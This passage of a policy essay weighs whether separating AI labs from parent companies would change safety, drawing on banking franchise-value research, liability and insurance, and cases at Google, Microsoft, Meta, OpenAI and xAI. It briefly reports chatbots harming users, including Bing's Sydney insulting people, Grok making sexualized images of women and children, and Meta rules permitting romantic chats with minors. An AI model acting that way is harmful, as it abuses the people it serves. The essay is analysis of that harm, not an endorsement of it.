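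That is a small gain, but a ban on cross-equity stakes would remove it. The ban would also change how much money Anthropic has, which matters in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Making Google sell its cloud business could end Google's incentive to give Gemini the best chips, which might narrow the gap between the leader and its rivals. These changes could all happen without changing the number of frontier developers, so a model that varies only that number can't predict the effect of vertical separation.

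## Whether high profits make companies more careful

Formal models of AI races largely leave out what each company already has to lose, which a breakup would also change. Google makes enormous profits from search, which a separate DeepMind wouldn't have. Economists who study banks have long argued that a bank with large future profits avoids gambles that could end it. They call these profits its franchise value, or charter value, because a bank that loses its charter loses its future profits. If the same is true of AI companies, a breakup could make developers less careful by making them less profitable.

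### Weighing a shortcut against the future

Suppose a company can take a shortcut, such as skipping a safety test, that is worth *G* to it now but has a probability *p* of ruining it. The company earns *A* a year. Its discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to it today. Its future profits are therefore worth

*A*δ + *A*δ² + *A*δ³ + … = *A*δ/(1 − δ).

It loses all of this if the shortcut ruins it, so it refuses when

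*G* < *p* × *A*δ/(1 − δ).

Here are three companies that can each take a shortcut worth 5 with a 10 percent chance of ruin:

| Annual profit | Discount factor | Value of future profits | Expected loss from the shortcut | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 9 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | 27 | 2.7 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Yes |

High profits encourage caution only if the company expects them to continue. The company in the last row earns as much as the one in the first row but cares much less about later years, perhaps because it expects a rival to overtake it soon. Many AI developers may be in the same position, since their leads last only months.

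A horizontal breakup affects both what a company expects to lose by taking a shortcut and what it could gain. If a company earning 10 a year becomes two companies earning 5 each, the expected loss for each is 4.5. Each would take a shortcut that was still worth 5, but would refuse one whose value had also halved to 2.5. Competition between them makes shortcuts more tempting because it lowers their profits and makes it more valuable to get ahead.

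### Banks under new competition

Banks are a natural place to test this idea because their owners keep the profit when risky loans pay off, but the government repays the depositors if enough of those loans fail. For decades American banks paid a flat fee for this deposit insurance, however risky their loans were, yet major problems only began in the early 1980s.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that competition had reduced banks' charter values, which gave banks less reason to avoid risk. The data, as described in the 1988 working paper of the same title, cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that bank risk rose as charter values fell. This fits the hypothesis, but a weak economy could also have both reduced charter values and made banks riskier.

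*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses between sound loans and a gamble that is worse on average but pays more if it succeeds. A regulator closes any bank that can't repay its depositors. Banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, which reduces their profits. In the model, banks refuse to gamble under the same condition as the company above, and with enough competition they all gamble.

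The usual remedy is to make owners risk more of their own money, but Hellmann and colleagues show that this can backfire. Suppose a rule makes the owners of the company earning 10 a year put in another 20, which costs them 3 a year because they could have earned more by investing it elsewhere. They now have 20 more to lose if the company fails, but their future profits are worth 27 less. Overall they have less to lose, so the rule makes gambling slightly more attractive. An expensive AI safety rule could similarly make companies more tempted to take any shortcuts it failed to prohibit.

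Limiting the number of banks raises their franchise value but doesn't fully prevent them from gambling. A bank can still take customers from the others by offering higher interest, and one that plans to gamble has a stronger incentive to do so because it expects to earn more on each additional deposit. Hellmann and colleagues therefore also recommend a ceiling on deposit interest rates. The comparable policy in AI would limit both the number of developers and how they compete, for example by setting a minimum testing period.

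The strongest statistical evidence comes from *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017). Between 1982 and 1995, American states lifted their bans on banks from other states, each at its own pace. A newly admitted bank was more likely to open near its home state. If California admitted banks from Arizona, banks in southern California would face more new competition than those in the north. This let Jiang and colleagues compare banks in the same state and year, so a statewide recession couldn't explain the differences.

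They studied 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They estimate that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition made a bank's share price 48 percent more volatile and reduced its charter value by 44 percent. Banks under more competition also relied more on fees and trading, and lent more often to new customers, whom they knew less well. In the published version, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) add that these banks lent to riskier companies.

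A volatile share price isn't the same as a bank failure, though. The result also depends on using the detailed measure of competition. When Jiang and colleagues used simpler measures, such as whether a state had opened its market at all, they found no significant effect on risk. They think the simpler measures also reflect other changes in a state's economy.

The same researchers also found, according to a Cato Institute research brief, that competition reduced banks' discretionary adjustments to the money they set aside for bad loans. Managers can use these adjustments to make profits look steadier, so competition seems to have made banks' accounts more reliable even though it made the banks riskier. If AI developers responded in the same way, competition would make them more dangerous but give regulators better information about them.

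### When competition makes banks safer

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and argued that the theory had left out borrowers. A bank with little competition can charge high interest. A business that owes a lot of interest needs a big success to have anything left over, so it takes more risks, and more of the bank's loans fail. Competition lowers interest rates and makes borrowers safer. In a later working paper, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no evidence of a trade-off between competition and stability.

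But lower interest also leaves the bank with less income to cover its losses, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo pointed out in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). For example, a bank might owe its depositors 102 and have lent 1 to each of 100 businesses. At 12 percent interest, four businesses fail in a normal year and the others repay 107.5. At 6 percent, only two fail, but the others repay just 103.9. If three more businesses than usual fail in a bad year, a bank charging 12 percent collects 104.2 and survives, while a bank charging 6 percent collects 100.7 and can't repay its depositors, even though its borrowers are safer.

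Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the two effects usually produce a U-shaped relationship between the number of competing banks and the risk of bank failure. The first few additional competitors reduce the risk because borrowers become safer, but beyond some point more competitors increase it because banks' profit margins become too thin.

The argument about borrowers has no close equivalent in AI, though the nearest may be a business that pays so much for an AI agent that it can't afford to have people check the agent's work. The argument about thin margins applies more easily, because a developer with money in reserve can survive a six-month delay to fix a dangerous model, while one that needs next quarter's revenue may not.

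Regulation also affects how much franchise value influences risk-taking. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, Furlong and Kwan (2005) studied American banks from 1986 to 2003. In the earlier years, high franchise value was clearly associated with less risk. The link later weakened, even though franchise values had risen substantially. Furlong and Kwan think it weakened because banks held more capital and regulators and lenders had begun to penalize risk more consistently. AI developers face much lighter supervision than banks, so profits may have more influence on how careful they are.

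### Harm to people outside the company

The franchise-value condition includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a shortcut has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins the company and does 1,000 of damage to the public. The company earning 10 a year would refuse the shortcut only if it were worth less than 9. It would take a shortcut worth 20, even though the expected harm to the public is 100. Higher profits raise this limit, but a company would fully account for the public's losses only if its future profits were worth as much as the damage.

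Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but it can't pay more than it has. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't fully compensate its victims.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers which AI companies could not pay a $20 billion court judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But the judgment could plausibly have bankrupted start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, and perhaps Anthropic.

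Trout used figures from mid-2025. Anthropic is now much larger, so a $20 billion bill is less likely to ruin it. A bill that size could still ruin smaller developers, and a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars might be more than even Alphabet could pay for.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous industries as legal liability grew. This suggests that large companies were moving dangerous work into businesses with few assets, where limited liability would restrict what victims could recover. A government could unintentionally have the same effect by separating a frontier laboratory from a rich parent company. Victims of a disaster caused by Gemini can now seek compensation from a company that also owns Google's search business, but after a separation they might have a claim only against DeepMind.

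Requiring companies by law to carry insurance or post a bond could restore some of that protection. Judson Boomhower studied oil and gas companies in Texas, which required them to put up money to cover environmental damage. Many of the smallest producers left the business, and the industry's environmental record improved. For AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so that developers would pay regular premiums instead of facing a remote chance of ruin. A developer could lower its premiums by being careful, provided the insurer could judge how careful it was.

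There is less evidence on whether companies with more market power protect outsiders better. Trout cites a 1986 study by Stephen Farber and Robert Martin, who found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later research contradicted this finding. Pollution is a closer comparison to catastrophic AI risk than banking is, because it mostly harms people who have no dealings with the company.

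Franchise value also encourages caution only if a disaster would end the company. A regulator can close a bank that can't repay its depositors, but no comparable rule closes an AI developer whose model causes serious harm. The government might rescue a large integrated company, since hospitals and banks depend on its cloud. Jayapal's ten-year charters could make the threat of closure more credible, but lawmakers might hesitate to refuse a new charter to a company that so many others depend on.

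### Ruin by falling behind

A company can also lose its future profits by being too slow. Suppose that refusing a shortcut leaves it with a probability *q* that a rival will drive it out of business, and that taking the shortcut removes this danger. If *V* is the value of its future profits, it now refuses only when

*G* < (*p* − *q*) × *V*.

If an accident is the greater danger, so that *p* is larger than *q*, high future profits still make the company more careful. If *q* is larger, they make it less careful. With a *p* of 10 percent and a *q* of 15 percent, a company with future profits worth 90 would pay up to 4.5 to take the shortcut, even if it brought no immediate gain.

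Google faced this problem when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" because they saw a threat to the search business. Search profits gave the company more to lose from a disastrous release, but also a strong reason to release something quickly. So it's unclear whether separating DeepMind from search would make the laboratory more or less careful.

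For a start-up, being slow is often a more immediate danger than causing an accident. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout applies to AI, distinguish companies that mainly fear being bankrupted by an accident from those that mainly fear being bankrupted by poor profits. The first kind may take more care than is best for society. The second takes less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely.

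For example, suppose an extra month of testing halves the chance of a ruinous accident from 2 to 1 percent. A rich company does the testing because it can easily afford to. For a start-up short of cash, the delay also raises the chance of running out of money from 20 to 25 percent. The start-up's total chance of failure rises from about 22 to 26 percent, so testing makes it less likely to survive even though the product is safer.

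Trout thinks this pressure, together with the race for market share, affects AI companies more than their inability to pay damages does. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He also cites studies that link thin margins to workplace injuries and to less safe products, including air travel.

A serious concern about a DeepMind spin-off is that it could be less careful without Google's profits. The new company's cash reserves could affect its caution more than its market value would. A judge who ordered the separation could require Google to leave it with several years of funding, which would make a delay easier to survive.

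### Profits as a prize

The prospect of high profits for the winner also attracts competitors and gives them more reason to hurry. The effect of high profits depends on whether a company already has them or is still competing for them, as a further example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose five developers each earn 10 a year, and one of them will eventually win an additional 20 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the additional profit is worth 180 today. A developer with a 20 percent chance of winning it values its future at 126, with 90 from its present business and 36 from the chance of winning. A shortcut with a 10 percent chance of ruin therefore has an expected cost of 12.6. If the shortcut is worth 5 now and raises the chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent, the total gain is 21.2, of which 16.2 comes from the better chance after allowing for the risk of ruin. The developer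 therefore takes the shortcut. Without the additional profit at stake, it would refuse, because the expected cost of 9 would exceed the gain of 5.

If the developer already had the additional 20 a year and no rival could take it, ruin would cost it 27 on average, and it would refuse. So a secure monopoly could be more careful than five competitors who each hope to become one, because that hope leads them to take more risk. The prize also makes competitors less careful in Gan's model.

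Investors expect large profits. By Trout's estimate, early 2025 valuations were about 30 times revenue at Anthropic, 75 times at OpenAI and 800 times at xAI. Such a high valuation gives a company's owners a lot to lose, but most of that value depends on future success, so it is weaker evidence of caution than the same value in established profits would be.

Spinning off DeepMind could divide these two kinds of profit between two companies. Google would keep its established search profits but no longer build Gemini, while DeepMind would build Gemini and depend mostly on profits it had yet to earn. Making it easier for customers to switch between models would reduce the future profits that companies are racing for, but it would also make existing profits less secure, which is the danger identified in the banking research.

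### Bell Labs and patient research

Profits can also make a company safer by paying for research that takes years to become useful. The best-known example is Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Regulators let AT&T recover much of its research spending from telephone customers, so its managers could wait a long time for results.

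AT&T's monopoly paid for the research, but other companies benefited from it because a 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents, most of them for free.

AT&T's research laboratory, Bell Labs, declined gradually after the company's 1984 breakup, which people sometimes cite as a warning that splitting up Google would destroy its research. AT&T kept most of the laboratory after the breakup, and in 1985 Steven Chu and his colleagues there used lasers to cool atoms, which later brought him a Nobel Prize. In 1996 AT&T put most of the laboratory into a new equipment company, Lucent, whose sales collapsed after the dot-com boom. By 2008 Lucent's successor was giving up basic physics research. The breakup contributed to the decline by exposing AT&T to more competition, but it was one of several causes.

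Google's search profits have similarly paid for long-term research at DeepMind. Google covered years of losses and wrote off about $1.5 billion of the laboratory's debt. DeepMind's best-known scientific result, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. An independent start-up would have struggled to spend so long on work with so little immediate revenue.

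It is less clear whether profits pay for safety research in the same way, because a monopoly chooses research that serves its own interests. Tim Wu recounts in *The Master Switch* (2010) that Bell Labs had built an answering machine by the 1930s, but AT&T suppressed it for fear that people would use the telephone less. An AI company might similarly fund research that makes its products more reliable but neglect research that could give it a reason not to release them.

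Size can still give a developer more reason to fund safety research, since the research costs about the same however many people use the result. Suppose a technique costs $300 million to develop and is worth $1 to a developer for each user it protects. A developer with 500 million users would pay for it. If a court split that developer into two companies with 250 million users each, neither would pay for it alone. If each could copy the other's work, each might wait for the other to pay.

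Trout thinks these problems help explain why AI developers neglect research on preventing catastrophes. In a survey he cites, about 70 percent of machine learning researchers said safety research should get more priority. OpenAI and Anthropic both did safety research while losing money, so profits aren't essential for it.

Developers could also pay for such research together. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, because they all save money when cars become safer. Trout suggests that AI developers could own a shared insurer that funds research on catastrophic risks in the same way. Two companies formed by a breakup could then pay for research that neither would fund alone.

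## Pressure from product divisions to release AI systems

Profits from search or office software can give a laboratory more time before it has to release a system, but the divisions that earn those profits want products in return. A product division has revenue targets and can usually estimate what a month's delay will cost, while a safety reviewer who asks for that month can only describe a harm that may never happen. If they disagree, the decision goes to executives who oversee both and control the reviewer's budget.

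The product division has a stronger case for releasing a system when a rival threatens the company's main business, because a delay then puts existing revenue at risk as well as new revenue. The division also has customers waiting, and a new model can reach them overnight.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's managers later spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, as Singh (2021) recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Google ended the talks in April 2021 and planned to have an ethics board, made up mostly of its own executives, review DeepMind's work. Google would decide if it and DeepMind disagreed about how quickly to proceed.

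Google, an integrated company, held back chatbot technology that an independent start-up later released. Its researchers had built a chatbot called Meena by January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, by May 2021, but the company didn't turn either into a general product. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pushed for a release, and that executives refused because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public the next year. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of the start-up's chatbots, killed himself.

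Google was cautious partly because it had a brand to protect. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because a mistake could damage its reputation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Google and Meta hadn't released anything like ChatGPT because both had a lot to lose from systems that make things up.

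### The "code red"

Google's managers declared their "code red" over ChatGPT that same month. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation with plans to speed up releases. Under a "Green Lane", Google would push the employees who check AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. In an interview with TIME that month, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, urged the industry to be more careful.

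Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Two years later OpenAI gave itself the option of lowering its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

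Bloomberg reported in April that members of Google's responsible innovation team had judged Bard unready because it could cause harm, and that their manager, Jen Gennai, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she hadn't made the decision alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with warnings and more safeguards. Even by her account, product leaders helped decide whether the reviewers' concerns should stop the launch.

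On April 20, 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other leading AI laboratory, saying this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Google had also begun counting DeepMind among its central corporate costs instead of its speculative investments, because other divisions were using more of its technology. Hassabis led the merged laboratory, so DeepMind's managers gained staff and computing power, but they now had to supply the model that Google needed for search.

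### DeepMind in 2026

Google has since moved DeepMind closer to the rest of the company. In April 2026 Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). On August 5 Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind and became its chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, doesn't have the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai, who told staff in a memo, "We have to accelerate all this work" (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Some leaders in Google's cloud division saw Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for sales (Jungco, *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*).

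Three weeks later, Google announced that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into the global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the move. Staff told managers that the team would be less independent and would see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that combining its responsibility teams would help them shape safety across its products.

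Google had earlier argued for nearly the opposite arrangement. In 2024 it moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. No public evidence shows that the 2026 move has led to the release of a dangerous model, but the move shows that an integrated company can change whom its safety testers work for without asking anyone outside the company.

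The pressure on DeepMind hasn't always led to faster releases. Google postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro several times in 2026 because it performed worse than rival models, especially at coding. Engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said DeepMind had neglected coding in 2025. One said Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat.

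Google's experience complicates the case for separation. Its search business seems to have made it rush the release of its chatbots, but also to have distracted DeepMind from coding. Coding matters more in the race because it can speed up work on later models. An independent DeepMind might have put fewer unreliable answers into search results but caught up sooner in coding.

### Bing and the test in India

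Microsoft had much less search revenue than Google to lose from an embarrassing chatbot, because Bing had only a few percent of searches. It also estimated in February 2023 that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them. In late 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation described in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft denied to The New York Times in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it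 had and that the board had approved the test only afterward.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in a 2026 case between Elon Musk and OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model wasn't very dangerous, but the companies needed to establish reliable habits before models became more powerful. OpenAI's board didn't know about the test because Altman hadn't told it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

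Microsoft launched the new Bing on February 7, 2023. Within days the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, was insulting users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months* found that users in India had complained about similar behavior the previous November, although it isn't clear whether that chatbot ran on GPT-4. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that reducing inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

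In an October 2022 meeting, a Microsoft vice president explained to the company's ethics and society team why it was moving most of them elsewhere. He said that pressure from the chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high", according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Semafor noted at the time that the company had historically been a leader in AI safety and ethics.

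The Bing case, which supporters of a breakup can cite as an example of a technology giant ignoring a laboratory's warning, involved two companies that were already separate. OpenAI had its own board and a formal right to take part in the safety review, but Microsoft could go ahead anyway because it had a license to the model and the computers to run it. If Google sold DeepMind and then licensed Gemini for search, DeepMind could face the same problem unless the contract let it cut off access or a regulator enforced the review.

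### Meta's chatbot guidelines

The clearest record of a company weighing engagement against safety comes from Meta. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages, written for staff and contractors, on what the company's chatbots could do. It allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

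Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A Senate investigation began within days, and Meta announced new limits on how its chatbots talk to teenagers. Current and former employees also told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had complained in 2023 that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring. This was a commercial problem because Meta wanted people to spend more time with the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

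The approvals suggest that more reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped. Several departments had examined the rules, but all belonged to the company that wanted the chatbots to succeed. Meta was also speeding up some of its other reviews. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its assessments of privacy and other risks, so product teams would usually get a decision immediately after completing a questionnaire. Meta said people would still examine new and complex problems.

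Meta has also moved its researchers closer to its products. FAIR, the laboratory that LeCun founded in 2013, mainly published research. In early 2024 Zuckerberg put it in the same organization as the team building AI for Meta's apps. In 2025 he moved it into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which cut about 600 jobs that October, including some at FAIR. LeCun left soon afterward to start a company. These changes gave product managers more influence over research, but there is little evidence that FAIR had ever acted as a check on releases. FAIR favored publishing its models openly, which some safety researchers considered riskier than keeping them private.

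### Grok on X

Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, began in 2023 as an independent developer and bought the social network X in March 2025. Its model, Grok, answers users publicly on X. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. X first restricted the feature to paying users. After regulators in several countries opened investigations, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

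A separate image generator could have made the same pictures, but X gave users a ready audience for them and a way to send them to the victims. Separating X from Grok would probably have reduced the harm. It would have been less likely to prevent the feature's release, because Musk controlled both companies before they merged and could have made the same agreement between them. A separation rule would have to require different owners, as Jayapal's framework appears to do.

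At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it created some risk and agreed that this applied to xAI too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

### Investors instead of product managers

OpenAI had no search engine to defend when it released ChatGPT and set off the emergency at Google. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, testified at the same trial that Altman didn't tell the board before the launch. Campbell told the court that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and gradually became more like a product company. OpenAI disbanded her team, which worked on preparing for AGI, and another that worked on controlling highly capable AI. In late 2025, OpenAI declared its own code red after Google's Gemini 3 overtook its models.

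Investors had influence over OpenAI from early on. OpenAI's charter promised that if another developer came close to building safe AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, wanted to protect this promise when Microsoft first invested in 2019. According to his notes, which Tech Brew describes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a developer.

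Employees can also have money at stake. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly because he had failed to keep it informed, staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and the board agreed to reinstate him within five days. Many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the board. Still, the episode showed how hard it is for directors to act against a company's investors and staff together.

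Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 19, 2026, but they can't easily replace its managers because the co-founders keep a narrow majority of the general vote. Alphabet and Meta also have founders with majority voting power. This protects the founders from impatient investors, but they may be impatient themselves. At Google, co-founder Sergey Brin told DeepMind to go faster.

A company can face pressure from the stock market to release a model even if no shareholder can order the release. Delaying a model could lower Anthropic's share price. If Anthropic then had to sell new shares to help pay for its computing contracts, it would have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Raising $10 billion takes 100 million shares at $100 each, but 200 million at $50. Employees who own shares also lose money when the price falls.

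Going public has not so far prevented Anthropic from delaying a release. It paused the general release of new advanced models 11 days after its listing. This is encouraging, but the company had not yet published even one quarter's results as a public company. A pause after a year of disappointing sales would be stronger evidence.

Integrated companies also face pressure from the stock market. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 4 percent on the day of the DeepMind reorganization. But Alphabet's shareholders also own the search and cloud businesses. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it.

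### What separation would change

An example with invented numbers shows how separation could either help or hurt. Suppose a laboratory can release a model a month early, which would bring in extra sales worth $200 million but carry a 1 percent chance of causing a scandal. A scandal would cost a separate laboratory $10 billion, but an integrated company $50 billion, because customers might stop trusting its other products. If a rival is threatening the integrated company's search business, releasing early would also save it $1 billion in search revenue.

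| Company | Gain from releasing early | Expected cost of a scandal | Releases early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated, search business secure | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Integrated, search business threatened | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| Separate laboratory | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes |

The first row resembles Google in 2021, and the second resembles Google after ChatGPT. Separating the laboratory in 2021 would have removed a reason for caution. Separating it now wouldn't stop the early release in this example, but it would make the release easier to deter. A penalty with an expected cost of just over $100 million would persuade the separate laboratory to wait, while persuading the integrated company would take more than $700 million. That advantage disappears if the separate laboratory urgently needs the revenue, since its gain from releasing early could then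 be far more than $200 million.

Jeff Dean's new company may provide some evidence. He left Google in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Google will be an investor and its cloud provider, so even this voluntary separation leaves a financial connection.

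Separation would stop a parent company's product managers from giving a laboratory orders, which is a gain when the parent is defending an old business. Otherwise, it would mostly shift the source of the pressure from colleagues with sales targets to customers, lenders and shareholders. Safety reviewers would still work for the company whose systems they review. OpenAI disbanded safety teams as an independent company, and the executives of a separate DeepMind could do the same. Jayapal's framework addresses that problem more directly by requiring a chief safety officer to report to the board, and Congress could apply this requirement to Google without breaking it up. McCauley's experience suggests that the officer would also need a way to reach the government, because OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last.

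## Safety practices of integrated and independent developers compared

Integrated companies should have worse safety practices than OpenAI and Anthropic if product managers usually win their arguments with safety reviewers, and better ones if a parent company's profits let developers be more cautious. Several organizations grade developers on safety, and the two independents lead in the newest grades. But Google is close behind OpenAI, and xAI, which is also integrated, trails Google by much more than Google trails Anthropic.

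### The grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire it sent to the companies, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

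| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** | **F (0.65)** |

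The risk assessment category covers testing models for dangerous abilities. The current harms category covers real incidents, military use and results on standard safety tests. The existential safety category covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in that category.

The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon because it focuses on developers of the most capable models. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), which does include Microsoft, scores companies in seven categories, with the most weight on risk assessment and on preventing AI models from secretly working against their developers. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 27 percent, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17 and Meta 5, while xAI and Microsoft scored 3 each. Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI partly because it did more to support safety research.

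SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed only the safety rules that developers had published for themselves. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI scored each document on 65 criteria, from 0 percent for a practice the document didn't mention to 100 percent for exemplary measures. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google had done some good safety research but made few firm commitments.

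All these scores are low, partly because the standards are demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also uses 65 criteria, draws on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

Anthropic came first in all three ratings, but the order of the others depended on what the raters measured. Google came second when raters gave research a lot of weight and fourth when they counted only written commitments.

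### Rules and outside testers

All seven American developers have published a safety framework, a document that explains how they will find and limit severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft and Amazon among twelve companies that have one. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but it took about six.

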